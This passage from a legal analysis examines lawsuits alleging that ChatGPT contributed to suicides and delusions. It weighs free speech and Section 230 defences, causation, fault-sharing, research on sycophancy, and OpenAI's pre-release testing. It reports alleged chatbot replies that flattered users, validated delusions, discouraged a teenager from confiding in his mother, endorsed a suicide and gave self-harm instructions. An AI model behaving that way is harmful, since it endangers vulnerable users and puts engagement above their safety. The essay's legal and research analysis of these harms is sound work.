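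Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, offered the best practical reason to side with the listeners. She told Bloomberg Law that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders, or dictate their answers on other political subjects. She compared chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011 even when the players were children. TechFreedom adds that the Court has repeatedly protected speech that disturbed people, including Maoist propaganda.

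Branum's concern is a good reason not to rule that AI output can never be speech, but it doesn't mean OpenAI should win these cases. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that words can be speech and still be incitement, threats or sexual exploitation, none of which the Constitution protects.

### What the *Garcia* judge decided

Judge Anne Conway considered these arguments in May 2025, when Character.AI asked her to dismiss Garcia's suit. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and neither side had presented evidence.

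Conway wrote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but that Character.AI could assert the rights of its users. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of young male customers. However, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media, and she thought it had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech.

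The judge therefore left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, although some headlines suggested she had ruled that it is not. Character.AI could raise the issue again once there was evidence about how its model worked. She also did not need to decide whether Garcia's claims would survive if the output were speech.

Critics thought the judge had avoided an easy question. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, the internet law expert Eric Goldman was incredulous that anyone would need to explain why words are speech. He expected defence lawyers to read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued for an early review of the ruling in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed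 the ruling, as *The Listener's First Amendment* notes.

Other courts have dealt with AI output without settling the matter:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because he could not prove "actual malice", a standard that the First Amendment requires when public figures sue for defamation. The judge thus handled the output much like a newspaper's words.
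- In July 2026 another judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
- In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that restricts personalised social media feeds for children. He described such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not as speech, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.

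The defamation cases suggest that judges can treat a chatbot's words as speech and still consider holding the company liable for them. The ruling on feeds is more useful to the families, though it concerned selecting existing posts rather than writing new text.

Lawsuits against OpenAI by families of people killed or injured in a mass shooting in Canada may give a clearer answer. Miller (2026) thinks those cases could decide whether chatbot conversations are protected (*US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*). In the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow has argued that free speech cannot shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), so the company has presumably raised that defence.

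### Words that help or encourage a particular act

The families could instead accept that ChatGPT's replies are speech but argue that the law protects them less than it protects a song. The judges in *McCollum* themselves listed several kinds of speech that the First Amendment does not cover, including "complicity by encouragement" and words that are an integral part of a crime.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) may be the families' best precedent. A radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The court upheld a negligence verdict even though the station had not intended any harm. It rejected the free speech defence, reasoning that using words to cause a physical injury does not excuse it. Later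 judges have confined *Weirum* to broadcasters who urge listeners to do something dangerous in real time. That description fits a conversation with ChatGPT better than it fits a music recording, at least where the replies encouraged the user to act.

Courts elsewhere have also allowed liability for words. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had agreed, for that ruling, to facts that made it liable for aiding the murders unless the First Amendment protected it, and OpenAI will not make a similar concession.

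Two criminal cases are closer to the ChatGPT lawsuits because each involved private messages to a suicidal person. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressuring her boyfriend to end his life and rejected her free speech argument. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court, ruling in the case of a man who had sought out suicidal strangers online, struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which can apply to words.

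If Schulman followed the Minnesota court, Cedric Lacey would have a stronger case than the Shamblins, because the explicit instructions he alleges could count as assistance and not just encouragement. The Massachusetts decision would help both families, but neither decision binds a California judge.

Carter and the man in Minnesota also knew what they were doing, whereas a language model has no intent in the legal sense. The families argue that speech requires intent, so the chatbot's replies are not protected. OpenAI can answer that incitement and deliberate encouragement of suicide also require intent, so those exceptions to protection do not apply. *Weirum* matters to the families largely because it lets them argue carelessness without having to prove intent.

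### Section 230

Under Section 230, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. For example, if a member of a web forum posts a message urging another member to harm himself, the victim's family generally cannot sue the forum for publishing it, but they can sue the member who wrote it. If the forum's owner wrote the message, Section 230 does not protect the owner.

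The law defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so more than one person can qualify. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the victim's family in a lawsuit over the Florida State shooting argues that OpenAI qualifies because it builds a product that communicates directly with users rather than merely storing what other people have written.

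This argument is strong because OpenAI's model, not another user, wrote the message "You're not invisible to me" that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

OpenAI's best reply is that a model works like a search engine or a summarisation tool, which the law firm Houston Harbaugh expects developers to argue. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and it responds to what the user types. Courts have protected search engines that show short extracts from websites. If ChatGPT closely summarised an inaccurate web page about a medicine, it would be odd to protect the search engine but not the chatbot.

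The comparison to a search engine is much weaker when the harm comes from something the model added. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The plaintiffs mostly complain about ChatGPT's warmth, agreement and encouragement, which it did not copy from a source. The comparison might help OpenAI more in suits over drug or medical advice, if the advice can be traced to published pages.

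In the San Francisco litigation, OpenAI appears to have invoked Section 230 only in the list of defences in its answer to the Raines' complaint. It filed that answer weeks after Bloomberg Law wrote that no company had yet used Section 230 in the chatbot cases. OpenAI appears not to have explained in any public brief how the statute would cover ChatGPT, and no court appears to have ruled on the point in these cases. The Daily Journal stated in August 2025 that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, which is a reasonable prediction, but courts have not gone that far.

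### Memory, flattery and a reply that endorses suicide

The plaintiffs hope to avoid the Section 230 and First Amendment defences by challenging ChatGPT's design rather than its words. Judges have accepted this approach in other technology cases. In 2023, Judge Kuhl held that neither defence barred the negligence claims against social media companies. Kerschner and colleagues note that courts separate claims over other people's content from claims over a platform's own design choices or failure to warn. They also note that courts have refused to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to claims about warnings. How well the distinction works for a chatbot depends on which feature is challenged.

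**Memory** is the easiest feature to treat as design, because turning it on by default is a choice about settings, not any message. The ruling on social media feeds helps the families, since memory also adapts the service to what a user has revealed. But stored details can't hurt anyone until ChatGPT uses them, so to prove that memory harmed Adam, the Raines would have to show the jury replies such as "I've seen it all". Schulman could allow those replies as evidence of what memory did and tell jurors not to hold OpenAI liable for the opinions in them, though jurors may find that instruction hard to follow.

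A flattering tone is harder to separate from content. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026, which alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no" and that the model validated whatever delusion a user presented. This seems to describe a design choice, but tone is also part of expression. Eugene Volokh told Bloomberg Law that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart, because "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative".

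An engineer could test a model for flattery without judging its ideas by putting the same factual question to it 1,000 times, varying only the opinion the user seems to hold, and counting how often the answer changes. If it changed in 300 cases, the model would be tailoring its answers to users' opinions, whatever the subject. A jury could call that a defect without favouring any viewpoint. The test would not work as well for ChatGPT's message that Adam's despair "makes sense in its own dark way", because there is no correct answer to compare it with. To fault that reply, jurors would have to decide that ChatGPT should have disagreed with him, which would mean judging content.

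The distinction between design and content almost disappears when a reply endorses suicide. The Shamblins object to "you did good" because of what it means. Even if they called the defect a missing filter, that filter would have to block the message because of its meaning. The families would do better to defend liability for the words themselves, using *Weirum* and the exceptions for aiding or encouraging a particular act. OpenAI's Section 230 defence would be weakest against this kind of claim because ChatGPT wrote the reply itself, but its First Amendment defence would be strongest.

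The Shamblins could also base a claim on OpenAI's failure to intervene. If its software could recognise that a user was about to die, OpenAI could have sent the conversation to a human reviewer without changing ChatGPT's replies. A duty to do so would still depend on what the user had written, but it would not penalise OpenAI for expressing an idea.

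## Did ChatGPT cause the deaths?

A family that proves ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was careless must also prove that this caused the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful death claims, which will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Juries could therefore reach different verdicts about the same model.

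### The substantial factor test

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the standard instruction that judges give jurors, defines a substantial factor as one that reasonable people would see as contributing to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause. Conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

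The California Supreme Court has written that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor, so OpenAI could not win merely by showing that depression or loneliness contributed more to a death than ChatGPT did. For negligence claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) adds that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

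The family must still prove that ChatGPT more likely than not contributed to the death. Jurors should find causation if they are 60% sure that ChatGPT made a small but necessary contribution, but not if they see a 40% chance that it was the main cause.

Jurors should compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had built the safer design or given the warning that the family says it owed. They should not imagine a world without ChatGPT, because the test concerns the defendant's wrongful conduct. For the Raines, an alert to parents is probably the easiest design to link to Adam's survival. It is harder to say what he would have done if ChatGPT had only refused to continue.

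OpenAI's best answer is that the death would have happened anyway. It could point to Adam's message that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. General Motors argued similarly in *Soule* that the collision would have broken the driver's ankles even in a well-designed car. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have given the jury a specific instruction on that theory.

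A history of suicidal thoughts does not make a death inevitable. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. Between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% after nine years. Most people who survive such a crisis do not later die by suicide, so a delay or an interruption can save a life. This helps the families in general, but each family still needs evidence that a different reply or an alert would have interrupted the crisis in its own case.

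### When suicide breaks the legal link

A defendant can contribute to a death and still escape liability if a superseding cause came afterwards. Courts once treated suicide as a superseding cause in every case. The main California decision on the subject is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), from the state's Court of Appeal. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he took his own life.

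The judges traced the old rule to English law, which treated suicide as a serious crime. California never did, so the judges felt free to write a new rule that distinguished careless defendants from those who meant to cause suffering.

If a defendant was only careless, the carelessness is not treated as the legal cause of a suicide when the person understood the act and had the power to refrain from it. But the defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an "uncontrollable impulse" to commit suicide. The judges rejected a narrower exception that would have excluded anyone who "knew what he was doing". The test is whether the person could have decided against suicide despite the illness.

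This exception may explain why the lawyers' petition for coordination uses medical terms such as "AI-related delusional disorder". If doctors support that description and testify that the delusions took away a person's control, the family's case could fall within the *Tate* exception. The Raines' case fits less well because their complaint does not allege that Adam was delusional. They could argue that ChatGPT deepened a depression he could no longer resist, but they would also need medical evidence for that.

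The *Tate* judges made liability much broader for defendants who meant to cause serious distress. The family has to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, not that the person was unable to refrain or that the defendant could have foreseen the death. In 2026, an appeals court applied similarly broad principles in *Fisher v. Fisher*. Two brothers had made a false police report about their mother's death. Another brother, a recovering alcoholic, suffered severe distress, started drinking again and died in a drunk-driving crash. The court upheld a verdict against the two brothers for his death (Axelrad, 2026, *Defendants are subject to a broad liability standard*).

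The Raines accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, but this broader rule may still not apply to their case. *Tate* excludes a defendant who acted deliberately without intending to injure anyone. OpenAI deliberately changed its rules on suicide and released GPT-4o, but the Raines would have to prove that someone there wanted to cause serious suffering. Wanting to increase use of the app, even at a known risk to users, would not be enough.

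The *Tate* judges left open whether a careless defendant is liable for a voluntary suicide that it could reasonably have foreseen. Later decisions have largely held that it is. In 1976 an appeals court held that suicide is a superseding cause unless it was reasonably foreseeable or the failure to foresee it was part of the carelessness. The California Court of Appeal applied that rule in *Green v. Healthcare Services, Inc* (2021), which resembles the ChatGPT suits in some ways.

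Jeffrey Green, 33, was a patient at a drug treatment centre in Anaheim. He gave a staff member a note asking her, if he left, to tell the police that he was suicidal. She assessed him for an hour and concluded he was not suicidal, and a supervisor ordered checks every 30 minutes. There was no sign that the staff member had passed on the instruction before she went home. Green died by suicide that evening. His mother sued, and the jury found that the centre's negligence was a substantial factor in his death.

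On appeal, the centre argued that jurors should have had the chance to treat the suicide as a superseding cause. The standard instruction requires a defendant to prove four things:

- The other person's conduct came after the defendant's.
- A reasonable person would consider it highly unusual or extraordinary.
- The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the person would act that way.
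- The resulting harm was of a different kind from the harm that the defendant's conduct could have been expected to cause.

The judges held that the instruction did not apply. The centre was negligent because it had failed to guard against a foreseeable suicide, so that suicide could not excuse it.

This reasoning would greatly help the families. If a jury found OpenAI careless for not protecting users who said they were suicidal, OpenAI could hardly call a suicide extraordinary. Adam Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts, and the complaint over Mathias Habib's death alleges that he asked it whether he should kill himself. The superseding cause defence is therefore probably weaker than the older cases suggest.

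But Green was a patient, and people at the centre had read and discussed his note. OpenAI can argue that it had no comparable responsibility for its customers and that no employee knew what those customers had written. The *Green* decision does not settle whether a company must protect someone who is not in its care, because the centre raised that issue only after it had lost at trial. OpenAI can also cite *Tate*, which the *Green* judges could not overrule. Judge Schulman may have to decide how to reconcile the two decisions.

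Defendants also have to raise the superseding cause defence early. The *Green* judges thought the centre had probably lost the defence by leaving it out of its answer, so OpenAI could lose it too if its full answer to the Raines doesn't include it.

The First County Bank case needs a separate analysis because Stein-Erik Soelberg killed someone else. Under the usual rule, another person's act does not excuse a careless defendant if that act was a reasonably foreseeable result of the carelessness. The estate will therefore need evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen violence against others, not only self-harm.

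### Misuse and shared fault

Misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was unforeseeable, which the manufacturer must prove under the standard jury instruction reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*. Jurors must also consider the misuse the sole cause of the harm, so the defence would not be complete if OpenAI's design or a missing warning contributed.

More ordinary misuse can still reduce the damages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, jurors may consider misuse when they divide fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury. In negligence claims, the Council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) requires the defendant to prove that the injured person was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. Jurors then decide that person's percentage of the fault,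 and the judge reduces the damages by that percentage.

In the *Green* trial, jurors assigned 65% of the fault to the centre and 35% to Green. They valued his mother's losses at $3.9 million, so the centre's share would be about $2.5 million.

The calculation is more complicated when someone else shares the blame. Suppose jurors value a family's losses at $10 million, with $4 million for financial losses, such as lost support, and $6 million for the loss of the person's companionship. They assign 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to the user and 20% to a clinic that missed signs of danger. Subtracting the user's 30% from the financial losses leaves $2.8 million, and California law allows the family to collect all of that from OpenAI. For the other losses, OpenAI pays only its 50% share, or $3 million. OpenAI therefore owes $5.8 million in total, although it could ask the clinic to contribute.

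OpenAI would find it harder to blame some users than others. California jurors judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, experience and intelligence. The *Tate* judges thought it would make no sense to call a suicide negligent if the defendant's carelessness had made it involuntary. So evidence that an illness had overwhelmed the person could help a family both defeat the superseding cause defence and reduce the person's share of the fault. A defendant who meant to cause the injury generally can't use fault-sharing as a defence.

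### What studies have found

Researchers cannot ethically give suicidal people a chatbot they expect to be harmful. Most studies therefore measure something other than suicide attempts, such as the quality of a model's replies or changes in users' loneliness.

McBain, Cantor, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' replies to single questions in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but directly answered those in the next group 78% of the time.

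This is good evidence that ChatGPT's caution was uneven. It is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in the long conversations in the lawsuits, because each question was asked with no earlier conversation. OpenAI has described longer conversations as a "particularly challenging setting".

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations, each 12 turns long, in which an imaginary user becomes more and more delusional. All eight tended to go along with the delusions more than they challenged them. The models offered help or a safety warning in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and did worse when the user only hinted at danger. These results support the allegation that models can reinforce false beliefs. But no real person took part, so the study cannot show how often such replies make anyone ill.

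Experimental evidence suggests that flattery changes what people think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies more highly.

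Because the researchers chose at random who received flattery, the flattering replies probably caused the difference. The plaintiffs could cite this to support part of their theory, that an agreeable chatbot can harden a user's beliefs and weaken their ties to other people. But a quarrel with a friend is very different from a suicidal crisis, and the study does not show that flattery would have the same effect in a crisis.

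The research on heavy use is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

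Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so this result does not show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may have used it more. The figures for Adam Raine's growing use are hard to interpret for the same reason. The factors that the researchers controlled in the experiment had mixed effects. Conversations about personal subjects slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

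Other studies have found benefits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians helped to build, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got access for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among the Therabot users who had depression, a larger improvement than in the waiting group. Researchers supervised the conversations and could step in, so the trial is much stronger evidence that a supervised chatbot can help than that GPT-4o can.

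In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died or left the app after a bad experience. These reports still deserve some weight, since the lawsuits also rely on individual accounts.

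None of these studies measured deaths by suicide. Together they make the families' theory plausible, especially for sycophancy and delusions, but they do not show that ChatGPT increases suicides overall. Even if ChatGPT helped users on average, OpenAI could still be responsible, because a chatbot could help many mildly unhappy people and seriously harm a few others.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis, as shares of weekly users and of all messages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third number in the table is based on the same total.

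| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that it may have flagged harmless conversations and missed concerning ones. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI called the figures initial and said later measurements might not be comparable. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026 would have shown such signs.

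These figures measure how often distressed people use ChatGPT, not how often it causes distress. Suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots. The US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. OpenAI's figure covers one week and only people who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The estimates are more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that very large numbers of people in danger were using ChatGPT.

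### How many suicides to expect by chance

In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, reported an age-adjusted rate of 14.1 suicides per 100,000 people for 2023. At a rate of 14, the number of suicides to expect among those users in a year is:

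67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,500

That is about 180 deaths a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The true number could be higher or lower, because suicide rates vary with age and sex and ChatGPT users are not a random sample. The lawyers also say the user figure undercounts minors. But any reasonable adjustment would still leave thousands of deaths a year among people who had recently used ChatGPT.

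A person's recent use of ChatGPT is very weak evidence that it caused their death, because many people who die by suicide will have used it that week, just as many will have used a search engine or watched television. Some will also have written to it about their feelings, because people in distress look for somewhere to talk.

The same calculation assumes that ChatGPT has no effect, so it cannot be evidence that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised every user's risk by 1%, about 95 more people would die each year. Nobody could detect those deaths from the yearly total of 9,500, because chance alone can easily move it by about 100 in either direction. A 1% reduction in risk would be just as hard to detect.

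Even a larger effect might not prove any one family's case. If researchers expected 100 suicides in a group of vulnerable users but found 130, ChatGPT may have caused the extra 30. Without further evidence, the chance that it caused any particular death would be 30 in 130, or 23%. If they found 250, the chance would be 150 in 250, or 60%, which is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard.

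A federal appeals court used this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. It held that plaintiffs who relied on population studies had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. There appears to be no such study of ChatGPT and suicide, so the families will have to rely mainly on evidence about the person who died, which can greatly raise or lower the probability that ChatGPT caused the death.

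### Evidence about one person

The transcripts are the families' most valuable evidence because they record what a person wrote before and after each reply. Jurors can see who first mentioned suicide, whether a plan became more definite after an answer, and whether the person was still undecided. In the *McCollum* case over Ozzy Osbourne's music, by contrast, nobody could know what John McCollum was thinking as he listened.

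In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers say ChatGPT fails to intervene when users are ambivalent. A different reply is most likely to change what someone does while they are undecided. Adam Raine, for example, wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it, and his parents say ChatGPT asked him not to. If he followed that advice, his parents can connect a particular reply to a lost chance of rescue, which is better evidence of causation than any total of flagged messages or hours of use.

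Some patterns in a transcript prove less than they seem to. Charbel Habib told KQED about 32 mentions of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in his son Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT. The words resemble what Mathias wrote on the back of his painting, which suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking. But a word count does not show who introduced the subject or how it affected his mood, and Mathias may have kept asking about an idea that already interested him. OpenAI could use other parts of a transcript in the same way, by pointing to replies that urged a user to seek help.

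Timing can help separate cause from coincidence. Allan Brooks alleges that he used ChatGPT without trouble for more than two years before its behaviour changed. If many other users also got worse soon after the same update, it would be harder to blame events in each person's life. Software companies often test new versions on randomly chosen users, and if OpenAI did that with GPT-4o, its records could show whether one version led to more crises than another. The plaintiffs have good reason to request those records in discovery.

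A victim's history of mental illness can help either side. OpenAI can argue that the illness would have led to the same outcome without ChatGPT. The family can answer with the eggshell plaintiff rule, which makes a defendant responsible for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Axelrad notes that the judges in *Fisher* treated alcoholism as a condition that made the brother unusually susceptible to distress, and that this did not excuse the defendants.

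Plaintiffs must still prove causation under this rule. The Californian with bipolar disorder whose suit Law360 described alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. He has to show that it made him worse than he would otherwise have become, but not that it gave him the disorder. Medical records from before he used ChatGPT could show how often and how severely he had been ill. Mathias Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems. That would make an earlier problem a less likely explanation, although a teenager can hide serious distress from his family and doctors.

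Expert witnesses will have to put this evidence together. The Judicial Council of California notes that plaintiffs need expert testimony when a question of causation is too complex for common experience, as it probably is here. Kerschner and colleagues, who write from the defence side, expect the plaintiffs' experts to discuss how validation and reinforcement affected the user, and OpenAI to respond by pointing to the user's earlier illness, other pressures in their life and their own actions. They compare the dispute to tobacco and drug litigation, where evidence that a product is risky does not prove that it injured a particular plaintiff.

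The experts will probably disagree. In the *Green* trial, one doctor testified that withdrawal symptoms had led to a preventable suicide, while another said that suicide is difficult to predict accurately. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding why someone died is much harder than judging a reply, because the person can no longer be interviewed.

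A jury can accept one expert's account without complete agreement or certainty if the transcript and medical records support it. The Raines have a detailed transcript that includes several moments when Adam might have accepted help, so they have a reasonable chance of proving causation despite his earlier suicidal thoughts. There is too little public evidence about Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti to estimate the chances of proving causation in their cases.

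## What OpenAI knew and whether it took reasonable care

To win a negligence claim, a family must prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death, that OpenAI owed the user a duty of care, and that OpenAI did less than a reasonably careful company would have done. The last two points depend partly on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before the death.

### Whether OpenAI owed a duty

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap handle in his host's bathroom. She knew about the crack but had not warned him. The California Supreme Court held that she owed him ordinary care, and it listed what judges should weigh before making an exception to that duty:

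- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether liability would help to prevent future harm
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant, and how it would affect the community
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost

Foreseeability favours the families, because OpenAI has had written rules on self-harm since 2022 and so expected users to raise the subject. The February 2025 Model Spec lists preventing serious harm to users among OpenAI's goals (OpenAI, 2025). The Raines quote another passage, which gives self-harm instructions as an example of harm a model could cause by obeying a user. The burden of a duty of care and its effect on the community are better arguments for OpenAI, because a broad duty could lead the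 company to refuse conversations that help people.

OpenAI's best precedent on duty is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counselling from pastors at a Los Angeles church. In hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of the pastors that he was sorry it had failed, but they did not tell his doctors. He died by suicide weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

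The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. Knowing that someone is in danger does not by itself create a duty to protect them. The court noted that the pastors had encouraged Nally to see doctors. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from counselling those who most needed it.

*Nally* is most useful to OpenAI when a family claims that the company failed to act. The pastors knew Nally and heard him say he wished he had died. If they had no duty to tell anyone, OpenAI can argue that neither did a company whose employees never read the conversation.

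The precedent is much less useful when a family says that ChatGPT's replies increased the danger. The pastors directed Nally towards help, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam it was wise not to confide in his mother. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that plaintiffs need a special relationship with the defendant if the defendant did not create the risk. The families say that OpenAI created it. OpenAI can also test ChatGPT's replies on thousands of simulated users before release, while a church cannot test a pastor this way.

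A duty to alert parents or emergency services would be harder to establish. In 2018 the same court found a special relationship between a university and its students during classes, partly because students depend on the university and it controls their surroundings. The families could argue that users depended on ChatGPT and that OpenAI controlled how it replied. But the court also said these relationships cover a limited group, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Judge Schulman could reasonably find that OpenAI had a duty of care over what ChatGPT wrote but no general duty to call for help.

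### Testing and rules before Adam Raine's death

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward after learning that Google would present a new model the next day. They also say that he refused requests from safety staff for more red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into a week. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites unnamed reports for the shortened schedule and quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process."

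These allegations may be true, but they are not specific to suicide. The staff who reportedly called the tests "squeezed" assessed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, had led a team that also focused on catastrophic risks. His statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is good evidence of a serious dispute inside OpenAI, but it does not show that another month of testing would have covered conversations like a lonely teenager's.

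The Raines' more relevant argument is about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They cite OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5, the model's successor. GPT-4o scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category when tested with single harmful requests, but 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before releasing GPT-4o. If so, its tests differed greatly from how Adam used the model.

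The lower score is documented, but the conclusion about 2024 is an inference. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's records from May 2024 should show whether anyone proposed longer tests, ran them or saw the results.

The changes to OpenAI's written rules are easier to document, although their effect on GPT-4o is uncertain. The Raines emphasise that, five days before launching the model, OpenAI published its instruction not to quit mental health conversations. But the *Model Spec* (2024) says that OpenAI had "not yet used" it in that form, though parts came from earlier training guidance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes it as future guidance for people who help train models by producing or rating answers. The published text therefore does not prove how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o.

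*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI posted on the day the Raines sued, says the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If that is correct, OpenAI began to move away from flat refusals more than a year before GPT-4o, which weakens the claim that it did so for the launch. The earlier date does not excuse the replies to Adam, since it would mean OpenAI had spent two years training models not to give the kind of instructions ChatGPT allegedly gave him.

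The Raines call the rules contradictory, partly because they say the Model Spec forbade ChatGPT to ask users what they intended. But OpenAI's introduction to the document lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default rules, so the Spec did not generally ban asking questions. The February 2025 version also ranked its rules by priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Do not encourage self-harm" above the user-level guidance on mental health discussions. Under those rules, ChatGPT should have followed the ban on encouraging self-harm if the two conflicted. The families' better argument is that OpenAI did not check whether the model followed the ban.

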